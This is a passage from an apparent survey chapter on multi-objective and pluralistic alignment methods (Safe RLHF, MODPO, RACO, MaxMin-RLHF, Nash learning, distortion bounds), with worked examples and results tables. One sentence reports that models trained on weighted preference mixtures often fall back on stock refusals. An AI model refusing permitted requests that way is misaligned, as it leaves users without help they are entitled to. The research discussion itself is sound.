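Here $c$ is the cost and $d$ is the limit. During training, a multiplier on the cost rises while the average cost is above $d$ and falls while it is below, so developers don't have to choose a weight in advance.

If every answer must score at least 4 for harmlessness, the general advice is chosen because it is more helpful than a refusal. *DARC* (2026), which applies a limit when choosing between candidate answers, argues that the chosen answer is always on the Pareto front. Any answer that was at least as good on both counts and better on one would also meet the limit, so it would have been chosen instead. This argument holds if there are no ties.

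Safe RLHF limits only the average cost, however, so it doesn't guarantee the balanced answer. A policy that gives full instructions 60% of the time and refuses 40% of the time averages 4 for harmlessness and 6 for helpfulness. This policy meets the same limit and is more helpful on average than general advice.

### Multi-objective DPO

Multi-objective DPO (MODPO), from Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, avoids reinforcement learning but still uses a reward model. The policy's implicit reward has to match the weighted sum of all the objectives, while each comparison provides information about only one of them. MODPO therefore subtracts an estimate of the rest. For helpfulness comparisons, the loss is

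$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{w_1}\Big[\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) - w_2\big(r_2(x,y_w) - r_2(x,y_l)\big)\Big]\right)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the implicit reward, $w_1$ is the weight on helpfulness, and $r_2$ is a separate reward model for harmlessness. Suppose one answer is 4 points more helpful than another but 1 point less harmless. With equal weights, the policy should learn an implicit reward gap of $0.5 \times 4 - 0.5 \times 1 = 1.5$. Putting 1.5 into the formula gives $\sigma(4)$, or a 98% probability that people would choose the first answer as more helpful.

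A simpler method, weighted DPO, uses a weighted sum of the ordinary DPO losses for the two objectives. It needs no reward model, but it loses information about the strength of preferences. In the same example, the first answer wins 98% of the helpfulness comparisons and 27% of the harmlessness comparisons. The average is 63%, so weighted DPO learns a gap of only 0.51. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) reports that models trained on such mixtures often fall back on stock refusals.

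Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on a safety task, BeaverTails, and on a task that required long answers to questions about a given text. In a simulation with known rewards, MODPO consistently beat weighted DPO and achieved trade-offs at least as good as those of RLHF with several reward models. Training one policy took 4.0 GPU hours on the safety task, compared with 13.8 for RLHF, and 9.4 on the long-answer task, compared with 34.0. All the evaluations used automatic judges. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that people's real preferences may not be weighted sums.

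### Training on conflicting gradients

Chen and colleagues developed Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives (RACO) to handle conflicting objectives without a reward model. Like weighted DPO, RACO starts with one DPO loss per objective, but it combines them differently during training.

The gradient of a loss is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and ordinary training takes small steps in the opposite direction. Two objectives conflict if a step that lowers one loss raises the other. Weighted DPO uses the weighted gradient $g_0 = w_1g_1 + w_2g_2$, so its steps can raise the loss of an objective with a small weight.

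Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), a method from 2021, looks near $g_0$ for a step that does as much as possible for whichever objective benefits least. To find it, CAGrad mixes the gradients in proportions $p_1$ and $p_2$ and adds a correction in the direction of the mixture. RACO limits each proportion to the weight that the user gave the objective:

$$G = g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{\tilde p_1 g_1 + \tilde p_2 g_2}{\|\tilde p_1 g_1 + \tilde p_2 g_2\|}, \qquad \tilde p_i = \min(p_i, w_i)$$

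The double bars denote a vector's length, and the constant $c$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction. Chen and colleagues added the limit on the proportions, which they call clipping, because CAGrad can favour a low-priority objective too strongly.

They illustrate this with two prompts, each with two possible answers, and two objectives that disagree about both prompts. We can call the objectives brevity, with a weight of 5%, and quality, with a weight of 95%. The policy has one adjustable number per prompt, so each gradient has two entries:

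$$g_1 = (1,\,-1.76), \qquad g_2 = (-1,\,0.24), \qquad g_0 = 0.05\,g_1 + 0.95\,g_2 = (-0.90,\,0.14)$$

To predict how a step along $g_0$ affects brevity, we multiply the matching entries of $g_1$ and $g_0$ and add the products, which gives −1.14. With a step size of 0.05, the brevity loss rises by about 0.06. The same calculation for quality gives 0.93, so the quality loss falls by about 0.05.

CAGrad's correction uses proportions of 69% for brevity and 31% for quality, although brevity has a weight of only 5%. Clipping reduces the 69% to 5% and leaves the 31% alone. The losses then develop as follows:

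| | Brevity loss | Quality loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Weighted gradient, 1 step | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| CAGrad, 1 step | 1.39 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| CAGrad with clipping, 1 step | 1.51 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Weighted gradient, 100 steps | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| CAGrad, 100 steps | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| CAGrad with clipping, 100 steps | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Only CAGrad without clipping lowered both losses in the first step. CAGrad with clipping left the brevity loss even higher than the plain weighted gradient did, because the correction pointed almost the same way as $g_0$ and mainly made the step longer. After 100 steps, the plain weighted gradient had the lowest weighted loss, close to the minimum of 0.199.

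### What the guarantee covers

Chen and colleagues prove that if the losses are smooth and the steps small enough, any policy RACO settles on is a critical point of the weighted loss, where $g_0$ is zero. The policy is also Pareto-critical, meaning that no very small change to it lowers every loss at once. They also prove that, with two objectives, clipping gives a stronger guarantee of progress on the weighted loss at each step than CAGrad gives without clipping.

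The guarantee doesn't show that RACO can reach trade-offs that weighted DPO can't, because weighted DPO would also stop wherever $g_0$ is zero. If a policy could set the probability of every answer independently, both methods would normally end up at the same policy. For the answer that is 4 points more helpful and 1 point less harmless, RACO would therefore learn a gap of 0.51, like weighted DPO, while MODPO would learn 1.5. The two methods can still produce different policies in real language models, because these have many critical points and their training ends early.

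Chen and colleagues point out other limits. A Pareto-critical policy need not be on the Pareto front, since a larger change might still improve every objective. The proof assumes that each step uses the whole dataset, whereas real training uses small batches. It also does not establish how much data RACO needs.

### Tests on summaries and safety

For the summaries, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B to balance quality against brevity. They compared RACO with weighted DPO and with AMoPO, another method without a reward model, which adjusts the weights during training. On 2,000 held-out pairs, they measured how likely the policy would be to give the better summary, and how likely to give the shorter one, if it had to give one of the two. With weights of 80% and 20%, the other methods generally improved the more heavily weighted objective and worsened the other, while RACO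 improved both.

However, this measure can't show that RACO found better compromises. When the better summary is the longer one, the two probabilities add up to 1, so one can rise only if the other falls. An improvement in both averages has to come from the pairs where the better summary is also the shorter one.

A second test avoided this problem by using newly written summaries, which two judge models scored for quality and faithfulness to the original post. RACO again had the better trade-offs with both language models, though the quality judge was built on GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

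For safety, they trained four 4-billion-parameter models on BeaverTails data: the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 base models and the versions already trained to follow instructions. GPT-5.1 judged the answers, with instructions to put harmlessness first. The table gives RACO's win rate, in per cent, at three weights on helpfulness:

| Model | Compared with | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, instruction-trained | Weighted DPO | 63.9 | 50.6 | 53.0 |
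| Qwen3, instruction-trained | AMoPO | 78.9 | 59.0 | 66.3 |
| Qwen3, base | Weighted DPO | 57.8 | 64.5 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3, base | AMoPO | 43.4 | 49.4 | 54.2 |
| Gemma 3, instruction-trained | Weighted DPO | 47.6 | 48.8 | 54.8 |
| Gemma 3, instruction-trained | AMoPO | 45.8 | 47.0 | 63.9 |
| Gemma 3, base | Weighted DPO | 57.8 | 59.0 | 70.5 |
| Gemma 3, base | AMoPO | 66.3 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

RACO won more than half the time in 18 of the 24 comparisons. The percentages are consistent with a test of 83 prompts. If so, chance alone could move a win rate by about 11 points either way, which means nine results are clear wins for RACO and the other 15 could be ties. The method also has an extra setting to tune, $c$, for which Chen and colleagues used values from 0.4 to 0.8 for different models.

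The RACO paper doesn't compare RACO with MODPO. It describes MODPO as needing separate reward models for different weights, but *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) notes that MODPO trains its reward models once and reuses them. Both methods do need a new policy for each set of weights.

### When the value of one step depends on another

Reinforcement learning usually gives an agent a Markov reward at each step of a task, which depends only on the current situation and action. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that some tasks have no suitable Markov reward. One example is to keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

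A small version shows why. A robot passes through two rooms and turns left or right in each. We want it to turn left twice or right twice. Let the rewards for left and right be $a$ and $b$ in the first room, and $c$ and $d$ in the second:

| Route | Total reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | $a + c$ | Yes |
| Right, right | $b + d$ | Yes |
| Left, right | $a + d$ | No |
| Right, left | $b + c$ | No |

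The two acceptable routes together earn $a+b+c+d$, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable routes therefore can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones, whatever numbers we choose.

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward if one exists. They ran it on random tasks in small environments, mostly with four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward, and such tasks became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random tasks may be quite unlike the ones people care about, so we can't infer from this how often the problem arises in practice. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) find that Markov rewards can't express most tasks in three broad classes, including those with several objectives and those that involve attitudes to risk.

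### What changes with a whole history or a vector

The robot's problem disappears if the reward can depend on the whole history. We can then give the robot 1 point if its second turn matches its first.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out how far this solution goes. The reward hypothesis, due to the computer scientist Richard Sutton, holds that we can think of all goals as maximising the expected total of a single reward. Bowling and colleagues show that a reward on whole histories exists if preferences meet four conditions from decision theory:

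- **Completeness:** for any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity:** preferences don't run in a circle.
- **Independence:** if A is better than B, then a gamble between A and C is better than a gamble between B and C at the same odds.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

A Markov reward needs a fifth condition, called temporal γ-indifference. Adding the same step to the start of two histories may shrink the difference in value between them but must not reverse which is better. The robot's task breaks this condition, because a left turn in the second room is better after a left turn and worse after a right turn.

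A vector of Markov rewards can also solve the robot's problem. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that some such vector can pick out any set of acceptable policies, provided the policies don't act at random. For the robot, one reward could give +1 for turning left in the first room and −1 for turning left in the second, and another could reverse the signs. Requiring both totals to be at least 0 allows only the two acceptable routes. Adding the rewards together can't distinguish these routes from the others, because the sum is always 0.

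Some goals need a vector reward even when rewards can depend on the whole history. Suppose the goal is to maximize average helpfulness while keeping average harmlessness at 4 or above. General advice is then better than full instructions, which violate the limit. Now suppose a coin flip decides between each answer and a refusal. The coin flip with full instructions averages 5 for helpfulness and 5 for harmlessness, while the one with general advice averages 2 and 7. Both meet the limit, so the coin flip with full instructions is better. This reversal violates independence, so no single reward can represent the goal. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and show that limits on averages can also violate continuity.

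These last problems apply to a chatbot that gives only one answer, but the robot's problem doesn't, because a reward model scores the whole answer at once and its score can depend on how the last sentence relates to the first. Circular preferences are also a problem for single answers, since they violate transitivity no matter how much of the history the reward can use.

Completeness, the assumption that a person can rank any two options or call them equally good, can fail too. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis means ruling out goals that can't be compared. A person may be unable to say whether a more helpful answer is better than a safer one, yet not consider them equally good. A vector reward can score helpfulness and safety separately without ranking the two answers, but training a policy on it still requires a weight, a limit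 or some other rule.

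## Choosing one policy for people who disagree

Developers who train one policy for many people need a rule for weighing those people's preferences against one another, even if they know exactly what each person wants. A chatbot may need a single policy because it can't tell its users apart, and Shirali and colleagues add that one policy for everybody may be better anyway where truth or safety matters more than individual taste. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the training loss in RLHF and DPO as a "hidden ballot box" because it applies such a rule implicitly.

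### One population, four rules

Suppose 60% of people value answer X at 1 and answer Y at 0, while the other 40% value Y at 3 and X at 0. Everyone picks the answer they prefer, and the developer knows all of these numbers. Four reasonable rules give four different policies:

| Rule | Probability of X | Utility for X's supporters | Utility for Y's supporters | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
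| Maximise the average | 0% | 0 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Follow the majority | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Maximise the worse-off group's utility | 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Match each answer's share of supporters | 60% | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 |

The 75% comes from balancing the two groups. If the policy gives X with probability $p$, X's supporters get $p$ and Y's supporters get $3(1-p)$. These are equal at $p = 0.75$, and any other value makes one group worse off.

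The majority rule and the proportional rule use only the 60–40 split. Maximising the average also requires knowing how much more Y's supporters care. Helping the worse-off group requires knowing which group that is, which can't be inferred from comparisons.

### Why comparisons favour a weighted sum

Comparisons don't fix the level of anyone's scores, so we can add 10 to both scores for Y's supporters without changing their choices. The average still favours Y, because it rises by 4 for both answers. But X's supporters now have lower scores than Y's supporters under every policy, so the max-min rule gives X 100% of the time. If we add 10 to both scores for X's supporters instead, the max-min rule gives Y 100% of the time.

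Shirali and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem. They consider any formula $f$ that takes an answer's scores from all user types, written as a list, and returns one number. The ranking it produces must stay the same when we add a constant to all of one type's scores. They take this to mean that the difference between two answers can depend only on the gaps between their scores:

$$f(\mathbf a+\mathbf c)=f(\mathbf b+\mathbf c)+g(\mathbf a-\mathbf b)$$

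Here $\mathbf a$ and $\mathbf b$ are the two answers' lists of scores, and $\mathbf c$ is any list of constants, one per type. Setting $\mathbf c=-\mathbf b$ shows that $f$ equals $g$ plus a constant, so $g(\mathbf a+\mathbf b)=g(\mathbf a)+g(\mathbf b)$ for any two lists. This is Cauchy's functional equation. If $f$ is continuous, or never falls when a score rises, then $g$ must be a weighted sum, so $f$ is affine, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant.

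Keeping the same ranking is a weaker requirement than keeping the same differences. For example, adding the constants can change the differences in the cube of the average, but not its ranking of answers. The cube ranks answers exactly as the average does, so the conclusion about rankings still holds.

The theorem rules out both the max-min rule and Nash social welfare, which multiplies people's utilities together. In the X–Y example, Nash social welfare would select X 60% of the time, but 100% of the time if we added 10 to the values for Y's supporters.

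The theorem covers only formulas that rate an answer by its own scores, so it doesn't apply to Borda count, which also takes the alternatives into account. It also assumes that comparisons show how large the gaps are between the values each person gives to different answers, which is true only if people choose with noise of a known form. In the X–Y example, people choose without noise, so multiplying the values for Y's supporters by 0.2 would change nobody's choices, but it would cut Y's average to 0.24 and make X the winner. Without noise, then, the average isn't well defined either.

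Developers could also collect other evidence. If everybody agreed that some answer was worthless, that answer could serve as a common zero, and the max-min rule would make sense again. Finally, the theorem doesn't determine the weights. Shirali and colleagues give everyone equal weight on ethical grounds, because anything else would need a strong justification.

### Training for the worst-off group

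Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, adopt the max-min rule on egalitarian grounds. They begin with a theorem about what a single reward does to minorities. If a minority makes up 20% of labellers, the pooled choice rates lie four-fifths of the way from the minority's own rates to the majority's. The fitted reward therefore has to miss the minority's reward by at least a certain distance:

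$$\|\phi^*-\phi_u\|\;\ge\;\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}$$

Here $\phi^*$ and $\phi_u$ are the parameters of the pooled reward and of group $u$'s own reward, $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the population, and $D$ limits the size of the features the rewards use. With two groups, $\epsilon$ is the distance between their choice rates. The bound is four times as large for a group that makes up 20% of the population as for one that makes up 80%. It implies a lower bound on how much worse a group does under the RLHF policy than under a policy trained for that group alone.

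They call this an impossibility result for single-reward RLHF, but any shared policy falls short of that standard when groups want different things. In the X–Y example, the max-min policy leaves X's supporters 0.25 below the best they could have and Y's supporters 2.25 below.

The algorithm first sorts labellers into groups by expectation-maximisation, assigning each person entirely to the reward model that fits them best. It then trains one policy with PPO. At each update, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and takes a step to raise that reward. In the X–Y example, a policy that started at 60% X would move towards X until it passed 75%, and then back towards Y.

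Group size doesn't affect the policy chosen by the max-min rule. If Y's supporters made up 1% of the population instead of 40%, the policy would still give X 75% of the time. A group also gets its preferred option less often the more it values that option. If Y's supporters valued Y at 30, a 3% chance of getting it would make them as well off as the others, so the policy would give X 97% of the time.

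In one experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write film reviews for simulated readers, 80% of whom liked positive reviews and 20% of whom liked short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority. The max-min policy wrote reviews that were both positive and short, but this conflict was easy to resolve because the two preferences are compatible.

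A larger experiment used the 7-billion-parameter language model Tulu2-7B. GPT-4 simulated labellers from groups with opposing tastes, and the clustering step assigned every labeller to the correct group after four rounds. The table gives results for one of three pairs of groups, in per cent. The win rates are against the untrained model, as judged by GPT-4.

| Training | Reward accuracy, group A | Reward accuracy, group B | Win rate, group A | Win rate, group B |
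|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, equal groups | 66.8 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 52.0 |
| Single reward, A twice as large | 72.8 | 48.8 | 57.8 | 44.0 |
| Single reward, A ten times as large | 71.6 | 42.0 | 55.1 | 45.1 |
| Max-min | – | – | 57.5 | 60.0 |

Once group A was twice as large, the single reward predicted group B's choices no better than a coin flip. The max-min policy's training data appear to have come equally from both groups, so comparing its win rate with the first row is fairer than comparing it with the lopsided rows, where the gap is much larger. Across all three pairs, max-min beat the equal-groups version by 1 to 8 percentage points for every group. Each win rate comes from only 50 prompts, so none of these differences is convincing alone, though all six favour max-min.

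### Nash learning as a game

Munos and colleagues avoid utilities altogether. In Nash learning, two players each choose a policy, and a general preference model estimates how often people would prefer one policy's answers to the other's. The aim is the policy with the best result against its toughest opponent:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

An opponent can always get 50% by copying the policy, and a theorem John von Neumann proved in 1928 guarantees that some policy never does worse than that. When both players use it, neither can gain by changing, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

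In the X–Y example, always giving X is the only equilibrium, because any policy that sometimes gives Y loses more than half its comparisons with X. In the three-group cycle, the equilibrium gives each answer a third of the time. Against this policy, any single answer beats one of the three by 2 to 1, loses to another by 2 to 1, and ties with itself, so it wins half its comparisons. A policy that always gave the same answer would lose two-thirds of its comparisons with the answer that beats it.

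Munos and colleagues use a variant of the cycle to argue that Nash learning treats diverse groups better than RLHF does. Suppose 30% of people prefer B to A, 35% prefer A to C and 35% prefer C to B, and everyone is indifferent about the other pairs. Nash learning gives A and B 35% of the time each and C 30% of the time. The Bradley-Terry fit puts A slightly ahead, so a policy that only maximised the reward would always give A. If the first group grew to 36% and the others shrank to 32% each, that policy would switch entirely to B, while the Nash policy would barely change.

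In practice, RLHF includes a KL penalty, which softens this contrast. The fitted scores differ by only about 0.03 between neighbouring answers, so with $\beta = 0.25$ and equal reference probabilities, the trained policy would give A 38% of the time, C 33% and B 29%.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that Nash learning without a KL penalty is the same as maximal lotteries, a voting rule Peter Fishburn studied in 1984. The rule picks a lottery over candidates that no other lottery beats on average. If one candidate beats every other by a majority, that candidate wins with certainty, so the rule randomizes only when there is no such candidate.

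Nash learning also differs from Borda count in that its choice doesn't, in principle, depend on how often each pair of answers appears in the data, because it uses the share of people who prefer one answer to the other. In the earlier example, extra comparisons with Z moved the reward model's first choice from Y to X. Nash learning would pick Y however common Z was, because Y beats both X and Z by a majority. With limited data, the preference model can still be less accurate on rare pairs.

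### Finding the equilibrium

Training a policy simply to beat its current version can send it round in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors. The average of all the past policies may still converge, but storing many copies of a language model is expensive. Munos and colleagues designed an algorithm, Nash-MD, whose latest policy converges by itself. They add a KL penalty for both players, which ensures that there is exactly one equilibrium. At each step $t$, the opponent is a mixture of the current policy and the reference policy:

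$$\tilde\pi_t\propto\pi_t^{\,1-\eta\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\eta\beta},\qquad \pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\tilde\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta P(y\succ\tilde\pi_t)}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. Suppose that in the three-group cycle the policy gives A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each, the reference policy gives each a third of the time, $\eta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$. The opponent then gives A 57% of the time and B and C 21% each. C wins 56% of its comparisons with this opponent because C beats A, while A wins 50% and B wins 44%. The new policy gives A 57% of the time, B 20% and C 23%, which is closer to the equilibrium.

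After $N$ steps with suitably shrinking step sizes, the KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most $8/(\beta^2(N+1))$. At $\beta = 0.1$, this guarantees a divergence of at most 0.01 after about 80,000 steps. The proof covers policies stored as a table of probabilities, not neural networks.

For language models, the algorithm samples one answer from the current policy and one from the opponent. It then adjusts the probability of the policy's answer according to how far its estimated chance of winning is above or below 50%, with a correction for the KL penalty. Munos and colleagues tried this on summaries of Reddit posts with different amounts of the starting model in the opponent. A large language model, PaLM 2, judged the results:

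| Weight of starting model in opponent | Wins against starting model | Wins against RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (self-play) | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| 12.5% | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| 25% | 98.9% | 51.9% |
| 37.5% | 98.7% | 56.1% |
| 50% | 98.5% | 50.1% |
| 75% | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| 100% | 94.3% | 14.8% |

A policy trained only to beat the starting model beat it 94% of the time but lost badly to the RLHF policy. Training against opponents that mixed in a small share of the starting model worked best. Munos and colleagues say the experiment doesn't show Nash learning to be better than RLHF, since the two relied on different learned models and nobody tuned the settings carefully. The experiment also used a single judge, so it can't show how the method treats a divided population.

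Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, apply the idea to image generators. They trained two Stable Diffusion models using Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of people's choices between images, with each new version of a model competing against the previous one. They report better results than earlier preference-based methods. Their loss uses which image won instead of the exact win rates, so it only approximates the game.

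### Giving each answer its share

Nash learning mixes answers when majority preferences form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, but not when a population is split between two answers. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object that if 51% of people prefer X and 49% prefer Y, both Nash learning and reward maximisation always give X. If two percent of the population switched from X to Y, both methods would always give Y.

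They propose that a good rule should satisfy four axioms:

- Moving an answer up in people's rankings never lowers its probability.
- If everyone prefers one answer to another, the policy favours it.
- Each answer's probability is at least some fraction $\alpha$ of the share of people who rank it first. The fraction can depend on the population's preferences.
- If the people who rank an answer first misreport their preferences, the answer's probability stays below a limit, which reaches 100% only if they are the whole population.

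Reward maximisation satisfies only the first two, and maximal lotteries satisfy only the second. A rule called random dictatorship satisfies all four. It picks one person at random and gives that person's favourite answer, so it would give X 60% of the time in the X–Y example.

With more than two answers, pairwise data aren't enough to run a random dictatorship, for the same reason that they can't support other rules that count first places. Kim and colleagues therefore use an upper limit. People who rank an answer first prefer it to every alternative, so their share can't be larger than the answer's result in its worst comparison:

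$$u_i=\min_{j\ne i}P(y_i\succ y_j),\qquad \pi(y_i)=\frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

In the X–Y example, the limits are 0.6 and 0.4, so the policy matches the shares exactly. If half of a population ranks B over A over C and the other half ranks C over A over B, all three limits are 0.5 and each answer gets a third, although nobody ranks A first. B and C each get two-thirds of their proportional share, and the rest goes to A. This may be a good result, since A is everybody's second choice, but it is accidental because the axiom does not consider second choices.

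The guarantee weakens as the number of answers grows. With $M$ possible answers, no method that uses only pairwise data can guarantee every group more than $2/M$ of its share in all populations. This is 10% of a group's share for 20 answers and almost nothing for the huge number of answers a language model can write. The limit on manipulation is also loose, since it only prevents a group of 20% from raising its favourite above 60%.

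Proportionality also conflicts with majority rule, which would always choose X because 60% prefer it, leaving Y's supporters with nothing. Kim and colleagues let developers choose a compromise between the two by multiplying each $u_i$ by $e^{bu_i}$, where a larger $b$ favours answers with broad support. At $b = 10$, X's probability in the example rises from 60% to 92%.

The method was tested on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Reward maximisation and Nash learning beat a random recommendation about 78% and 77% of the time, but never recommended some films that people had ranked first. The proportional policy beat a random recommendation only 60% of the time, but gave every film at least 49% of its share.

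With a 3-billion-parameter language model and simulated people choosing among ten colours, the method had a win rate of 62% against the untrained model, compared with 86% for DPO. Even so, the worst-treated colour got only 9% of its share. On more realistic prompts, with groups that preferred different styles, the worst-treated group got 50% of its share, compared with 38% under DPO. The two methods' win rates were almost the same. GPT-4.1 both made the choices and classified the answers in that test, which added noise.

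### Measuring the loss in average utility

The rules pursue different goals, but we can still compare how much average utility each gives up. Gölz and colleagues measure this by distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method delivers, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect. In the X–Y example, the ratio is 2 for the majority rule, 1.6 for max-min and 1.4 for proportionality. Max-min's distortion has no upper limit. If 99% of people valued X at 1 and the rest valued Y at 0.01, max-min would choose X only 1% of the time, and the ratio would be 100.

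For methods that learn from comparisons, they assume that every utility lies between 0 and 1 and that each person follows the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(x \succ y)=\sigma\big(T\,(u(x)-u(y))\big)$$

$T$ is called the temperature, although here a higher value makes choices less noisy. At $T=5$, someone who values one answer at 1 and the other at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

Some loss is then unavoidable, because the logistic curve flattens out. At $T=5$, a gap of 0.1 moves a person's choice probability 12 percentage points away from 50–50. A gap of 1 is ten times as large but moves it only 49 points. Many people with weak preferences can therefore cancel out a few with strong ones.

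To see what this costs, suppose 20% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 80% value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.1. Every comparison splits almost exactly 50–50, and a tiny adjustment to the shares makes the split exact. The special answer has an average utility of 0.20 and the others average 0.08, but nothing in the data distinguishes them. With many answers, no method can do much better than guess, so it loses a factor of about 2.5. As the weak preferences shrink towards zero, the factor approaches

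$$\frac{T}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-T}}{1-e^{-T}}$$

This bound is the slope of the logistic curve at zero divided by its average slope over gaps from 0 to 1, which is 2.53 at $T=5$. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee less distortion. With two or more comparisons per person, a method that tracked who made which choice might do better, but the bound still applies to RLHF and Nash learning.

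Nash learning never does worse than this bound. Its policy wins at least half its comparisons with every allowed policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues enclose the logistic curve between straight lines, which turns "wins at least half" into a statement about average utilities. The guarantee holds for any reference policy, any KL limit and any choice of pairs in the data.

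RLHF and DPO have weaker guarantees than Nash learning. With no KL limit, their distortion is at least about $T$ when $T$ is large, which is roughly twice that of Nash learning. It is at most the square of the Nash bound, which gives 6.4 at $T=5$. With a KL limit, their distortion can grow exponentially with $T$.

This can happen when the comparisons involve answers that the policy can't give. Suppose the data come from another model that nearly always writes answer C, but the KL limit lets our policy write C only very rarely, so its real choice is between A and B. In the population, 97% of people value C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0, while the other 3% value B at 1 and the others at 0. A has an average utility of 0.194 and B has 0.03. At $T=5$, A beats B 71% of the time, but B beats C 3.6% of the time and A beats C only 3.2% of the time. If C is 150 times as common in the data as A or B, the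 fitted ranking depends mainly on those rare wins against C, and RLHF moves nearly all the probability to B. The distortion is 6.5. Nash learning would compare A with B directly and choose A.

Later work makes the exponential result look less alarming for ordinary training. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace it to this mismatch between the answers in the data and those the reference policy gives. They study a version of RLHF that clips the learned rewards. In a representative case, its distortion grows roughly with $T$ times the logarithm of the largest mismatch. When there is no mismatch, RLHF matches the best possible guarantee up to a constant factor. This work refines the original result, and Haghtalab is an author of both papers.

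### What the worst case leaves out

A bound of 2.53 means that people lose at most about 60% of the achievable utility, but a particular population can lose less. Suppose we divide the values in the X–Y example by 3, so that they lie between 0 and 1. At $T=5$, X wins 50.7% of comparisons, so Nash learning always gives X and the distortion is 2. At $T=4$, X wins only 48.2%, so Nash learning gives Y and no utility is lost, although the worst-case bound is still above 2. As choices become perfectly decisive, the bound grows without limit, but the distortion in this population stays at 2.

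The worst-case populations are also balanced so that every comparison is a tie. Real populations may be far from this balance, and the bounds don't measure how far. The bounds also leave out errors from generalising between prompts, because they treat each prompt separately and let the policy assign any probability to any answer.

Like the max-min rule, the ratio requires a common zero point. Adding 1 to every value in the original X–Y example would change nobody's choices, but it would lower the majority rule's distortion from 2 to 1.4.

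### Guarantees for every group

A policy can have low distortion for the whole population but high distortion for some of its members. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the Nash guarantee to groups. A chatbot often has some information about its users from their settings or past conversations, and the paper uses this to let the policy differ between users. If the chatbot could identify who supported X and who supported Y, it could give each person their favourite, and the average utility would be 1.8 instead of 1.2.

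If no groups overlapped, it would be easy to run Nash learning once for each. But a person may be over 60, a parent and an expert, and can receive only one policy. Treating every combination as its own group would leave too little data for each, since ten overlapping groups can form 1,024 combinations.

Their algorithm, groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF), keeps a weight and a probability distribution over answers for each group. A user gets a weighted mixture of the distributions of all their groups. When the user chooses between two answers, those distributions shift towards the winner, and a group's weight rises if its distribution looks better than the mixture. The final policy averages the policies from every round. With enough data, each group's distortion is at most the Nash bound, measured against the best single distribution for that group. The number of comparisons needed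 grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but a group half as large needs twice as many.

The guarantee improves when a group's members agree. If they all share a favourite answer and the KL limit allows the policy to give it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1. Otherwise, the extra loss depends on how far the group's best shared policy falls short of giving each member their own favourite. At $T=5$, a shortfall of 0.05 adds at most 0.08 to the loss.

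Brodkey and colleagues tested this on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with six overlapping groups based on such things as age, gender and coffee expertise. They also had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate six explanations of why the sky is blue from the viewpoint of 16 imaginary people. The ratings served as utilities, and each learner saw one simulated comparison per person. The table gives the average distortion of the worst-treated group:

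| Policy | Coffee | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every option equally often | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Nash learning left the worst-off group of coffee drinkers worse off than serving the four coffees at random did. It raised the average for the whole population but lowered it for several groups. The simulated choices followed the ratings without noise. The worst-case bound on distortion is infinite under that condition, but Nash learning's distortion was only 1.28. With noisy choices at $T=4$, the coffee results were similar, with distortions of 1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for Nash learning.

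These studies were exploratory. The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at some of the data, partly to include groups whose tastes differed from the average. They also treated ratings as utilities on a common scale, so a person who rates every coffee generously counts as better off than one who rates them all harshly.

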